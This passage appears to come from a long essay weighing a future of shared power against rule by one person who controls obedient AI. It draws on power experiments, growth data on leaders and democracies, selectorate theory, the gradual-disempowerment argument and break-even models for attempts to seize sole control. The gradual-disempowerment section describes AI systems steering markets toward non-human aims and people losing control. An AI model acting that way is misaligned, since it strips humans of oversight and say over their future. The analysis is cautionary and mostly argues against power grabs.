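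Another commenter doubted that safety has the effect Herd describes, because many people are already physically safe and still worry about what others think of them. A ruler with the same worry might try to control the culture. Herd thought this was a fair concern but far milder than the fear of being overthrown and tortured. He added that the easiest way to be liked is to give people what they want.

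One reader of Herd's essay called its evidence "wishful thinking". The reader argued that hurting people for profit or pleasure doesn't excuse past rulers, because good people don't hurt others even when tempted. Herd replied that a ruler whose AI can outproduce everyone has no use for profit. Davidson is more worried about who would seize power, but he agrees with Herd on this part. He notes that people with dark triad traits often behave badly because it gets them something, so they might act better once they have everything.

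The argument works well for harm that is a means to something else, since a ruler with robots doesn't need slaves in his mines. It works less well when the ruler's desires are about other people. In the discussion of Davidson's piece, one commenter suggested that most desires beyond physical needs are of this kind, such as wanting unconditional love or wanting everyone to cower in fear. Machines can produce unlimited food, but a ruler who wants to be feared needs someone to fear him. The commenter drew some comfort from this, because such a ruler would at least keep humans alive. Another participant replied that the ruler might find AI companions funnier, kinder and more attractive, and replace people with them.

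### Experiments on power

Psychologists have studied the effects of power by giving some people more of it than others. In the most famous study, the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues randomly assigned 24 young men to be guards or prisoners. They had planned to run it for two weeks but stopped after six days because some guards had become abusive. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier used the archives to show that the organisers had told the guards how they wanted the prisoners treated. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam did not coach the guards in a similar study of 15 men, published in 2006. Those guards were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them.

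In later experiments, reported in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders decide how much money they and their followers would earn. Leaders could pay themselves more by choosing options that reduced the group's total. In the first study, with 478 people, leaders did this more often when they had more followers or more options to choose from. In the second, with 240 people, those who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power over time. This is some of the best evidence against Herd, because the leaders faced no rivals and still behaved worse as their power grew.

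Other results suggest that power strengthens whatever character a person already has. In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues asked 102 students how important it was to them to be caring, fair and generous. Some students then wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool, with the points serving as tickets in a $100 lottery. After writing about power, students who cared less about being moral took about 7.5 points, and those who cared more took about 5.5. After writing about an ordinary day, both kinds of student took about 6.5. If power works like this, it matters even more who ends up in charge.

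The best laboratory support for Herd comes from Jon Maner and Nicole Mead's *The essential tension between leadership and power* (2010), which reports five experiments. Most leaders acted in their group's interest, but those who enjoyed dominating others withheld useful information and shut out the most skilled members, though only when they might lose their position. Aleksandra Cislak and colleagues found a related pattern in *Power corrupts, but control does not* (2018), using questionnaires from almost 1,800 people. People tended to be less aggressive or exploitative if they felt in control of their own lives, and more so if they had power over others. A secure ruler would have the most of both, so we can't predict from this result how he would behave.

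Not all of these effects are reliable. In the 2006 paper *Power and perspectives not taken*, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to recall either having power or being in someone else's power, and then to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. A third of the first group drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to others, compared with 12 per cent of the second group. *Many Labs 3* (2016), which repeated well-known experiments with more than 3,000 people, tried another test from the same paper and found no effect of power.

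None of these experiments tests secure, unlimited power, and no experiment could. The researcher grants the power and can take it back, the stakes are usually a few dollars, and participants afterwards return to people who may ask what they did. Being watched probably makes participants behave better than a ruler would, but being short of money may make them behave worse than someone who already has everything. Participants are also invited to lead, so the studies leave out whatever drives people to seek sole control.

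### What a satisfied ruler leaves over

Even a ruler who isn't good could be useful to the woman if he wants very little. Herd asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy alone. If the answer is one, about 20 billion are left over.

But someone who doesn't need a galaxy may still keep it. MacAskill and Moorhouse look at how much the very rich give away today. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5 per cent return, they could give away $800 billion a year without getting poorer, but they give about $50 billion, or roughly 6 per cent of that income. This is weak evidence about what someone with a galaxy would do, but it doesn't suggest that people give away whatever they can't use. A ruler might also want something without limit, such as more shrines to himself.

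A single ruler might do less harm to places far away from him. In the comments on Davidson's piece, one reader guessed that most of the universe would be fairly good under a dictator, the regions he could easily communicate with would be worse, and the places he saw in person would be bad. On this view, few people who seek power have strong wishes about galaxies they will never visit. Another reader disagreed, arguing that a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows would send machines to gather and store the energy of every star in reach, and wouldn't let anyone else waste it.

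Slepnev spent much of his statement attacking what he calls the "they will give us 1%" argument, the hope that even a selfish ruler would spare a small share for everyone else. Herd replied that 1 per cent of a vastly larger economy would make people better off than they have ever been. Whether 1 per cent is enough depends on the value function. The results below assume that the ruler divides what he gives away equally among everyone, nobody trades, the woman's side is a thousandth of the population, there are a billion units in total, and the value function is the same saturating curve as before.

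| Share the ruler gives away | Linear values | Saturating values |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | about 10% |
| 6% | 0.006% | about 45% |
| 99% | about 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Even at 99 per cent, both columns only reach what equal division would have given the woman. A generous ruler can give her as much as a shared future would, but he gives her more only if he favours her values or prevents the threats that people would otherwise make against each other. He could also take her share back whenever he liked.

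She can now estimate what a single ruler is worth to her. Leaving threats aside, she valued the shared future at 10.7 per cent. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the ruler shares her values, a 20 per cent chance that he is easily satisfied and lets everyone else share the rest, and a 5 per cent chance that he is cruel, at minus 20. In all other cases he gives her nothing. Convergence is left out, because it would help a shared future about as much. The total is

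0.1 + 0.2 × 10.7 − 0.05 × 20 ≈ 1.2.

After subtracting the harm from threats, the shared future was worth 9.7, so on these figures it is about eight times as good as the ruler. If she weights harm ten times as heavily, the shared future falls to 0.7 and the ruler to about minus 8. The probabilities are invented, but she can see which ones matter. Even if the ruler were certain to be easily satisfied and never cruel, he would score only about a point more than the shared future does after subtracting that harm. To do much better, he would have to be far more likely than a random person to share her values.

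### Yourself as ruler

That condition seems to hold if the ruler is the woman herself. *An even deeper atheism* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines this idea, starting from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human value is fragile. Two sets of values can agree about every familiar case and still differ slightly. If a very powerful agent reshapes the whole universe to fit one set as closely as possible, the result may be almost worthless by the other. Yudkowsky's example is a future that has everything people want, except that nobody gets bored, so they repeat one perfect experience forever.

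People usually apply this argument to AI, but Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't also apply to humans. Some of his friends would be content with the repeated experience, so by Yudkowsky's standard their ideal future is worthless. Classical utilitarians have much in common in daily life with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But if they could shape the whole universe, classical utilitarians would want to fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. A person who accepts this reasoning might decide that only she can be trusted with the future.

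She will change too. She might read a book or fall in love and never have quite the same values again. By the same reasoning, she should distrust her future self and want the person she is now to take control before anything changes her. Carlsmith describes this view to show what some common assumptions about AI imply if they aren't qualified, but neither he nor Yudkowsky holds it. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI with arbitrary goals.

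A secure ruler might live long enough for small chances of a change in her values to add up. Suppose she has a 1 per cent chance each decade of drifting to values she would now consider worthless. After a thousand years, the chance that she still holds her present values, or something close to them, is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. She could have her AI freeze her values to prevent this, but then she would also keep all her present mistakes.

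The other doubts about a ruler also apply to her. If she is seriously planning to take control, she belongs to the group Davidson worries about, and people with dark triad traits don't usually think of themselves as cruel. The honest leaders in Bendahan's experiment behaved worse over time, and she has no special reason to think she would be different. Her neighbours would also have more to fear from her than from a lazy or easily satisfied ruler, because her values are linear. She would always have a use for one more galaxy, so she would leave nothing for anyone else.

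Carlsmith suspects that the standard is the problem. If people were judged by whether others would like the universe they would build with unlimited power, hardly anyone would pass. People live together anyway because checks and balances spare them from, in his words, "having to find out". He doesn't think dividing power is enough, since a world divided among agents who all care about worthless things would still be worthless. He thinks people with good values also need enough power to protect themselves, though not all of it. One reader of the essay pointed out that ordinary population growth also adds people whose values differ from one's own. Each person has less relative power among 8 billion people than among 800 million, yet few would think themselves better off in the smaller world.

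## What the record of democracies and dictatorships shows

The leaders in the experiments controlled only small sums of money, but economists have also measured some of the results of real rulers controlling whole countries for decades. None of those rulers was as secure as the woman's ruler would be, so she can't assume that he would behave as they did. But she can learn from the record how much has depended on who was in charge, and what gave governments a reason to serve the people they ruled. She can then ask whether that reason would survive the transition.

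### How much depends on one ruler

Countries often replace their leaders when the economy is in trouble, so a change in growth after a change of leader doesn't show that the leader caused it. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying only leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the state of the economy doesn't determine when such deaths happen. For the 57 such deaths since the Second World War with enough data, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with average growth in the five years after. If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more around these dates than it usually did in the same countries.

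In fact it varied about 31 per cent more than usual. From this, Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average, or better than about five leaders in six, adds around 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. The estimate rises to 2.1 points for autocrats, but they could detect no effect in democracies. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9 per cent a year after his death. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and then grew by 2.4 per cent a year.

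Across the 57 leaders' deaths that Jones and Olken studied, the average change in growth was almost exactly zero, so a new leader was about as likely to do worse as to do better. In autocracies, they found a wide spread of results, which the economist Dani Rodrik has called a "risky gamble".

The effect was strongest among autocrats without political parties or a legislature to restrain them, and the woman's ruler would have neither. The poorest countries showed no effect on average, perhaps because a weak state limits what even a dictator can do. AI could give a ruler a government that carried out every order, so more would probably depend on him than on any of the 57.

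Someone choosing a single ruler would learn little from the candidates' records of economic growth. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much each of 650 leaders had contributed to growth, using a method similar to the one used to measure how much individual teachers raise test scores. They could distinguish only about 45 of the 650 from a leader who made no difference. Growth is so erratic that judging leaders by average growth during their time in office produces larger errors than assuming all leaders are equally good. If a country grew six percentage points faster than usual under one leader, the best estimate would typically credit that leader with about one point.

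Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, had the largest positive effect of any leader on their list. Raoul Cédras, a general who overthrew Haiti's first democratically elected president and brought foreign sanctions on the country, had the clearest negative effect. Easterly and Pennings agree that leaders' effects vary more in autocracies, but growth there is also more erratic, so good leaders are just as hard to identify as in democracies. *Shrinking dictators*, which uses a similar approach, estimates that leaders' effects vary at least as much in democracies. The evidence that individual leaders matter is therefore better than the evidence that they matter more under autocracy.

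### Democracy, income and hunger

Dictatorships tend to collapse during recessions, so new democracies start out poor, and a simple comparison of democracies with dictatorships makes democracy seem to cause a slump that began before it. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) corrected for this in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals.

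They tried three methods. One allowed for each country's recent income and its lasting characteristics. Another modelled which countries were likely to become democratic, given their recent income, and compared those that did with those that didn't. The third relied on democracy's tendency to spread through a region in waves, which pushes some countries toward it for reasons that have little to do with their own economies. All three suggest that a country that becomes a democracy is 20 to 25 per cent richer after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. Daron Acemoglu told MIT News that hardly any of the gain is visible five or six years after the change.

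A gain of 20 per cent over 25 years is about 0.7 points of growth a year, a third of the standard deviation in autocrats' effects on growth. If both estimates are right and autocrats' effects follow a bell curve, a little over a third of autocrats would produce faster growth than the average democracy. But Easterly and Pennings found that nobody can reliably tell which ones, even afterwards.

Later work has made the 20 per cent figure less certain. *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness* allows the effect to differ between countries and puts the average gain at about 10 per cent. Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026), in *The Political U*, divide governments into democracies, autocracies and hybrids, which combine elections with weak accountability. Using data on about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024, they find that hybrids are about 20 per cent poorer than either full democracies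 or full autocracies, which differ little from each other. Losses from changing systems do not fully explain the gap, since the average hybrid lasts almost 15 years and the long-lived ones are poorer too.

One explanation for this, which Campos and colleagues take from Martin McGuire and Mancur Olson, is that powerful people have more reason to help the economy grow when each takes a larger share of it. A secure dictator who takes half of all income gains 50 cents whenever the economy grows by a dollar, so he has a reason to build roads. If ten rivals take 5 per cent each, each gains only 5 cents from that growth and does better by grabbing what he can before the others do. If this is right, a future with a few competing AI owners and powerless voters could be poorer than either a real democracy or a secure dictatorship.

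Dictators also exaggerate economic growth. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth figures with satellite records of each country's brightness at night, which governments can't easily fake. The same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and he estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, a true rate of 2 per cent becomes a reported 2.7. If a government did this every year for 25 years without correcting its figures, its economy would look about 19 per cent larger than it was. An error of that size could hide a real gap between the autocracies and democracies in Campos and colleagues' data, although hybrid governments may exaggerate too.

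Average income is also a poor measure of how the worst off fare. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no famine has ever occurred in a working democracy with a free press, because a government that faces voters and journalists has a strong incentive to prevent mass starvation. Critics point to disputed cases such as the 2005 food crisis in Niger, which had an elected government. They also note, as Sen himself did about India, that democracies often tolerate chronic malnutrition, which kills slowly and gets less press coverage. Even so, the argument suggests that elections protect people best from disasters that everyone can see.

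### Why a leader pays for public goods

Sen's argument assumes that leaders act to keep their jobs. *Selectorate theory*, which Goldstein and Salib use in their case for democracy, makes the same assumption. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues set out the theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the winning coalition is about half the voters. In a dictatorship, it may be a few generals and officials, even if millions of people vote in elections that decide nothing.

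Suppose a country has a million people and its leader has $100 million to spend. He can give the money to his supporters as private favours, or spend it on public goods such as roads and clean water. Each dollar spent on public goods produces $10 of benefit, divided equally among the population, so spending all the money on them gives each person $1,000 of benefit.

| Supporters the leader needs | Each supporter gets from private favours | Each supporter gets from public goods |
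|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 500,001 | about $200 | $1,000 |

In a country of a million people, a leader who needs only 1,000 supporters wins them over with favours, and everyone else gets nothing. A leader who needs half the population builds waterworks instead, because clean water is worth more to his supporters than the cash he could hand out. He may be just as selfish as the first leader, since the theory assumes only that both want to stay in power.

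The size of the coalition relative to the selectorate also matters. If a dictator needs 1,000 supporters out of a million candidates, a supporter who defects to a rival has little chance of a place in the rival's inner circle. Supporters will stay loyal for much less than $100,000 each, so the dictator can keep the rest. A king who needs 501 of 1,000 nobles has to pay more, because each noble has about an even chance of a place in the next winning coalition.

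In the earlier model of moral public goods, people got what they collectively wanted because they could agree to pay for it. Selectorate theory explains why a leader would provide it. But it also predicts more spending on waterworks than on anything the woman would call the best use of a galaxy, because voters reward leaders who benefit them personally.

A ruler with an obedient AI needs no supporters, so he could keep the whole $100 million. The table has no row for him because the theory predicts spending from what a leader must do to stay in power. He would have no reason to bribe generals, and he would build waterworks only if he wanted people to have clean water. Even fairly cruel dictators in the past spent part of their budgets keeping other people satisfied, whereas the woman's ruler would spend all of his on what he wanted.

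### What the record loses when a ruler needs nobody

Past rulers also lived off other people's work. In McGuire and Olson's argument, the dictator builds roads because his subjects use them to produce things he can tax. A ruler who relied on machines for production would still want a large economy, but he wouldn't care whether people could take part in it. Growth and ordinary people's welfare used to rise together in most countries, but under such a ruler the economy could grow without people becoming better off.

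The same change affects the finding about democracy and income. Acemoglu and colleagues found signs that democracies grow faster partly because they provide better schooling and health care, though they are less sure of this than of the main result. If human work no longer adds much to output, healthy and educated citizens won't make a country much richer. Democracy's advantage in measured income would then shrink, though its citizens might also need that advantage less. But a ruler would lose his economic reason to pay for schools and hospitals, so the comparison of how well people live would probably shift in democracy's favour.

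Soldiers and police also limited what autocrats could do, because they could refuse orders. The autocrats Jones and Olken studied had different effects on growth even under this limit. Without it, the gap between the best and worst rulers should be wider.

Honest advice would have the opposite effect. During China's famine of 1959 to 1961, local officials reported harvests that didn't exist, and the state took grain from people who had none to spare. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised to triple meat production and met his target by slaughtering so many animals that he crippled production in later years. A ruler with an accurate AI would avoid such mistakes if he wanted to, so the part of the historical spread in growth due to bad information would disappear, while the part due to what rulers wanted would remain. No one has separated the two in the data, and the woman mainly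 needs to know about the second.

Death limited how long any ruler's influence could last. Suppose a country gets a new autocrat every ten years, chosen at random, and that the 2.1-point spread is correct. Over 200 years it has 20 rulers, whose good and bad effects partly cancel out. The standard deviation of its average growth is 2.1 divided by the square root of 20, or about 0.5 points. With a single ruler who lived for 200 years, it would be the full 2.1 points. If he were one standard deviation better than average, the economy would end up about 60 times as large as under an average ruler. If a succession of 20 rulers had average growth one standard deviation above what was expected, the economy would end up only about two and a half times as large. Equally bad luck would leave the economy smaller by the same factors. AI advice might narrow the spread in growth, but if rulers differ as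 much in how they treat people, those differences wouldn't average out under a single ruler either.

It is harder to predict whether a single ruler after transformative AI would exaggerate growth statistics as autocracies do. Martinez found that autocracies overstate growth more when they have more to gain from it or face fewer constraints. A secure ruler would gain little from impressing foreign lenders or his own officials, but nobody could stop him from lying, and fewer people could check his figures.

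### The institutional case for markets and democracy

Goldstein and Salib ask whether AI or space settlement would remove something that the usual arguments for markets and democracy depend on. They conclude that most of the arguments still hold and that several get stronger.

One argument for markets is that they use knowledge that isn't available elsewhere. A worker may not know which of two jobs she prefers until someone offers her both at different wages. An AI planner could process information far better than Soviet planners did, but Goldstein and Salib doubt that it could get this kind of information without offering people real choices. They add that, according to economic theory, if a market is competitive and has no failures such as monopoly or pollution, no planner can make one person better off without making another worse off.

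They also expect those failures to become less severe. AI could make it cheaper to detect fraud, enforce contracts and measure the damage polluters should pay for. People who expected to live for thousands of years would have selfish reasons to care about the distant future. And since everyone can use a scientific discovery, a larger population lowers its cost per person. A $1 billion discovery costs a dollar each for a billion people and a cent each for 100 billion.

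This argument is a good reply to the claim that a benevolent AI planner would give people more of what they want, but it is weaker against a single ruler, who may not be trying to satisfy anyone else. A ruler who wants to fill the galaxy with shrines, for example, doesn't need prices to find out what his subjects would prefer.

Goldstein and Salib see no reason why democratic leaders, who need votes, would stop funding public goods. They think cheap and powerful weapons might even give leaders more to fear from citizens, which would make a credible way to promise to share wealth more valuable to the rich. They also value elections as a way to remove bad rulers without bloodshed, especially if those rulers could live for centuries.

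Goldstein and Salib's argument about moral progress depends on competition. Someone who wants to protect his values from criticism can withdraw into the desert, but he may die there, and his values may die with him. Those who stay and try to persuade others also risk being persuaded. If open debate favours true views over catchy ones, society should improve over time. Goldstein and Salib say this works only if isolation brings hardship. After the transition it may not, because a group with its own star and machines could live comfortably without ever talking to anyone else.

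However, they don't think their case needs moral progress. Markets serve people's preferences even when everyone is selfish, so a future with fixed values could still have high welfare. They concede that they measure welfare by what people choose, and that permanently fixed values are more worrying for anyone who thinks welfare is something else, such as pleasure.

The woman does think so, and the studies of growth don't use her measure either. National income counts what digital workers produce, whether they enjoy their work, hate it or feel nothing. Easterly and Pennings observe that many of history's "Great Men" are almost as famous for tyranny as for economic achievement. Because her values are linear, even a large difference in early growth may hardly affect her score. If a democracy and a dictatorship would eventually settle the same 20 billion galaxies, she would care little that one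 was 20 per cent richer after 25 years. She would care far more about what they do with the galaxies, which no study of growth has measured.

### When a state no longer needs its citizens

Goldstein and Salib compare pessimism about AI with Karl Marx's pessimism about industry. Marx saw falling wages and concentrated wealth, and predicted a crisis that only the end of capitalism could resolve. Instead, liberal countries developed welfare states, wages rose and more people gained political power. But factories and armies needed people, who could strike or refuse to serve. If that pressure produced the reforms, the comparison is less reassuring about an economy that runs without people.

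Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues develop this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), to which Goldstein and Salib reply. Kulveit and colleagues argue that once AI systems outperform people at most tasks, demand for human labour will collapse, and wages may fall below what people need to live. Taxes on AI companies could prevent starvation, but a state that lived on those taxes would have "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". AI systems would also control a growing share of the economy's decisions and resources, so markets would increasingly serve non-human aims. People could lose control of the future without a coup or even a clear decision to exclude them.

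Goldstein and Salib answer that voters don't want to starve and will demand a share of the wealth. Today only a minority depends on government payments, but if AI took most jobs, a majority would. Those payments would also let people keep directing the economy as customers. If the government taxed 60 per cent of what AI produced and gave it to ordinary people, most of the economy would still have to produce what they wanted to buy.

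They also think that *Gradual Disempowerment* misapplies the idea of a rentier state, which lives on unearned income and can ignore its citizens. The Gulf oil states are the usual examples. According to the economist Hazem Beblawi, such a state depends mainly on income from abroad, which only a few people are needed to collect. A country that taxed AI would instead depend on the AI's domestic owners. If they refused to pay or threatened to shut down production, the state would lose revenue, just as it does now when workers strike. Norway has a great deal of oil, but its government needs votes, as well as private companies to extract the oil, and it still responds to its citizens.

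Goldstein and Salib argue that if one company instead owned all the AI, an elected leader could easily seize the company or tax it heavily and share out the proceeds, because nearly all voters would gain. They expect this arrangement to slow growth but to be stable as long as most voters aren't the ones producing the wealth.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that human wages must collapse. If AI time is scarce and there is plenty of valuable work, an AI that can earn $1,000 an hour doing research won't take a job worth $50 an hour, which leaves that job for a person. But this reverses if AI is limited by a shortage of things people need to live, such as energy, because AIs and people then compete for them. They don't claim to know which effect would be stronger.

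These replies are convincing as long as elections decide who controls the AI, but less convincing about whether elections would continue to do so. A threat to shut down production works only if the owners can carry it out, and a government with AI police could stop them. Seizing the company also creates a new risk, because the state would then own the source of its income, and Goldstein and Salib say this is what makes the Gulf states unresponsive. Courts, parties and a civil service protect Norway from this, but AI officials would preserve that protection only if they refused illegal orders, whoever gave them.

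Broad ownership would help, because many owners are harder to coerce than one. Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to spread ownership, and widespread ownership to keep the government responsive. But redistribution itself requires a responsive government, so a democracy would be much safer if it shared out ownership of AI while it still needed its workers than if it waited until it no longer needed them.

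The woman valued the shared future at 9.7 and the single ruler at about 1.2. Gradual disempowerment is a reason for her to lower the first figure, since a future that begins as shared may not stay that way. If the risk were a small elite that gave her side nothing, the single ruler would look better only once the chance of that reached about 88 per cent. If the risk were rule she considered worse than extinction, at minus 20, a chance of about 29 per cent would be enough.

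## Counting the cost of a contest for sole control

The woman has so far compared a shared future, worth about 10 points to her, with rule by whoever happens to win, worth about 1. A ruler she chose herself might be worth far more, but he would first have to defeat everyone who wanted to keep a say. She should therefore compare the shared future with the attempt to put him in power, including the chance that it fails.

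### The chance of success an attempt would need

Let S be the value of the shared future, R the value if her preferred ruler wins, and F the value if the attempt fails. If the chance of success is p, the attempt is worth pR + (1 − p)F. This is more than S only if

p > (S − F) / (R − F).

The right-hand side is the break-even chance. In Goldstein and Salib's example of a small group seizing power, S is 45, R is 50 and F is 0, so the break-even chance is 45/50, or 90 per cent. The group's chance of success is only 20 per cent. Goldstein and Salib also consider a shared future worth only 15, which lowers the break-even chance to 30 per cent, still above the group's chance. If the shared future were worth 10, the two options would have equal expected value.

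That tie is close to the woman's own situation. Suppose she puts S at 10 and R at 50. R is lower than the 80 scored earlier by a ruler with exactly her values, because a contest does damage even when the right side wins and her candidate may not want exactly what she wants. If failure is worth nothing, her candidate needs a 20 per cent chance of winning. But some failures would be worse than extinction by her values. If half of all failures leave the shared future intact, worth 10, and half lead to a ruinous war or a cruel victor, worth minus 20, then F is minus 5 and the break-even chance is 15/55, or about 27 per cent.

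| Value of the shared future (S) | F = 0 | F = −5 | F = −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| 15 | 30% | 36% | 50% |
| 10 | 20% | 27% | 43% |
| 1 | 2% | 11% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 9% | 29% |

*Break-even chance of success when R = 50*

The break-even chance gets very low at the bottom of the first column, but in the other two columns it stops falling. Believing that a shared future is worth almost nothing therefore doesn't make nearly every attempt worthwhile. Once S is close to zero, its exact value hardly matters, and the result depends on R, F and the candidate's real chance of winning.

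R is easy to overestimate, because most reasons for a low S also lower R. If the best futures are a narrow target, a ruler can miss it too. Suppose the woman lowers S to 1 for this reason, and lowers R to 5 because her candidate probably has a slightly different target. With F at minus 5, the break-even chance is 60 per cent, much higher than before she became so pessimistic. If R were also 1, he would have to be certain of winning.

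A very low S is also hard to maintain under uncertainty, as MacAskill told John. A 20 per cent chance that the shared future is worth 30 would by itself raise S to 6.

F can also mislead if it is set too high. A serious but failed bid for permanent control would be unlikely to leave the shared future as it was, because the losers' opponents would have reason to arm, to suspect one another and perhaps to make a bid of their own. Setting F equal to S ignores this damage, so the break-even chance falls to zero and trying appears to carry no risk.

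The chance of winning is the hardest input to check. Writers on lock-in sometimes imagine a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power, and Goldstein and Salib point out that nothing in history has met that description. AI might change this, but any estimate of the odds rests on theory, not on a record of successes. Rivals' chances of winning sole control also can't total more than 100 per cent, so if ten groups each believe they have a 27 per cent chance, at most three of them can be right.

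### Viatopia and the trouble with thresholds

The woman might object that 10 points is not good enough, and that she should aim for a future that meets some minimum standard. MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) could be read as proposing such a standard. It describes *viatopia* as an intermediate state of society that is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody in it yet knows what that future looks like. MacAskill compares it to a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

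MacAskill contrasts aiming for a viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations have usually found their ideals repellent. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problem and then the next one. MacAskill thinks they would struggle during the transition, when many huge problems will arrive together and someone will have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, a very low risk of catastrophe, and decisions that leave many futures open.

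The notes to another edition of the essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, formally define a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50 per cent of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with a 50 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 50 per cent chance of extinction would just qualify, as would one certain to end up half as good as the best. MacAskill estimates that the future will be 5 to 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one if humanity survives, and by that estimate we are not in a viatopia now.

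Goldstein and Salib designed their example to test this definition. The group seizing power has a 20 per cent chance of creating a viatopia, while the shared future has a value of 45 and is certain to fall just short of one. Someone who wanted to maximise the chance of viatopia would choose the seizure, even though its expected value is less than a quarter of the shared future's. Goldstein and Salib say they are unsure which option MacAskill's view recommends. They reject thresholds and ask which institutions produce the most value on average.

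The objection is sound against anyone who thinks reaching 50 per cent justifies any risk, but it is less clear that MacAskill thinks this. His definition uses expected value. Before anyone knows whether the seizure will succeed, a society that attempts it has an expected value of 10, so it is further from being a viatopia than the society it would replace. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) also criticise a similar rule, "Maxipok", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that people should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. They argue that this treats nearly all futures as either close to worthless or close to the best, and so ignores ways of improving the ones in between. A rule that maximised the chance of viatopia would likewise ignore the difference between 10 and 45.

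A threshold of this kind also moves when people revise their idea of the best feasible future. Suppose a society is worth 60 per cent of that best, and then someone discovers that a future twice as good is feasible. The society drops to 30 per cent and is no longer a viatopia, though nothing in it has changed. The break-even chance, however, stays the same if S, R and F all halve.

The definition also allows for the view that how a future comes about matters. MacAskill treats an outcome as a society's whole history, so someone could hold that no history in which a dictator seizes power is near-best, however kind the dictator. On that view, R would be lower than the results alone suggest.

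### When every group reasons the same way

If the woman's side can use the formula to justify a bid for sole control, so can groups with entirely different goals.

Suppose ten groups have linear values and equal strength. They can each take a tenth of all resources, or they can fight until one group has everything that's left, which destroys a fifth of the total. Fighting gives each group a one-in-ten chance of getting 80 per cent, an expected share of 8 per cent, while peaceful division gives each group 10 per cent. With N groups and a fight that destroys a fraction d of the total, each group expects (1 − d)/N instead of 1/N. So if the fight destroys anything, every group expects to do worse by fighting, including groups that consider everyone else's plans worthless.

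This holds even though linear values are the most favourable to gambling. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly concludes that rivals with different values may each expect more from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight.

Fighting also prevents trade in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, which models two countries competing for a resource that both could use to produce goods. War always leads both countries to arm in this model. They may also arm under a peaceful settlement, because a stronger army improves a country's bargaining position, but they typically arm less. If each of the ten groups spent a twentieth of its share on weapons it never used, each would have 9.5 points left, which is still better than 8.

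Equal strength is a large assumption. Suppose one group has a 30 per cent chance of winning and the other nine share the remaining 70 per cent equally. The strong group can expect 24 points from a fight, so it will refuse an equal share of 10. It should still accept 30, and the others would then get about 7.8 each instead of the 6.2 they could expect from fighting. Peace is better for everyone if each group's share matches its chance of winning, but the weaker groups then get less than an equal share.

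A procedure for avoiding a fight can fail if it ignores how strong each side is. In *Parity Promotes Peace* (2013), two sides compete for a prize that they can't divide, and they can agree to toss a fair coin for it instead of fighting. If they are about equally strong, they accept the coin toss. If one is much stronger, it prefers to fight because it has a better chance of winning that way. A coin weighted to match their strengths could spare both sides the losses of a fight, but they would have to agree on the weights.

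Compromise is difficult when strength is secret. In *The Compromise Game* (2009), each of two players knows only their own strength and can fight or compromise. If either fights, the stronger player gets a high payoff and the weaker a low one. If both compromise, each gets something in between. Rational players always fight. A player with the greatest possible strength has no reason to compromise, so anyone who does must be weaker. A player at the next level of strength can then expect to beat anyone still willing to compromise, so they fight too, and the same reasoning applies at each lower level.

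People in the experiment often compromised, however, and fought more when compromise paid less. This is mildly encouraging, though players in a laboratory aren't competing for permanent control. If governments hid what their AI systems could do, they would be in a similar position to the players, and a reliable way to inspect each other's systems would remove one reason to fight.

### What one person gains by seeking power

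Few people could bid for sole control, but someone who expects the future to go to waste might still gather as much power as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse's case against this rests on a calculation in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. Suppose almost nobody would come to share your values, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if you held all power. If you start with a billionth of all power and multiply it a hundredfold, you raise the future's value to a millionth, a gain of about one part in a million.

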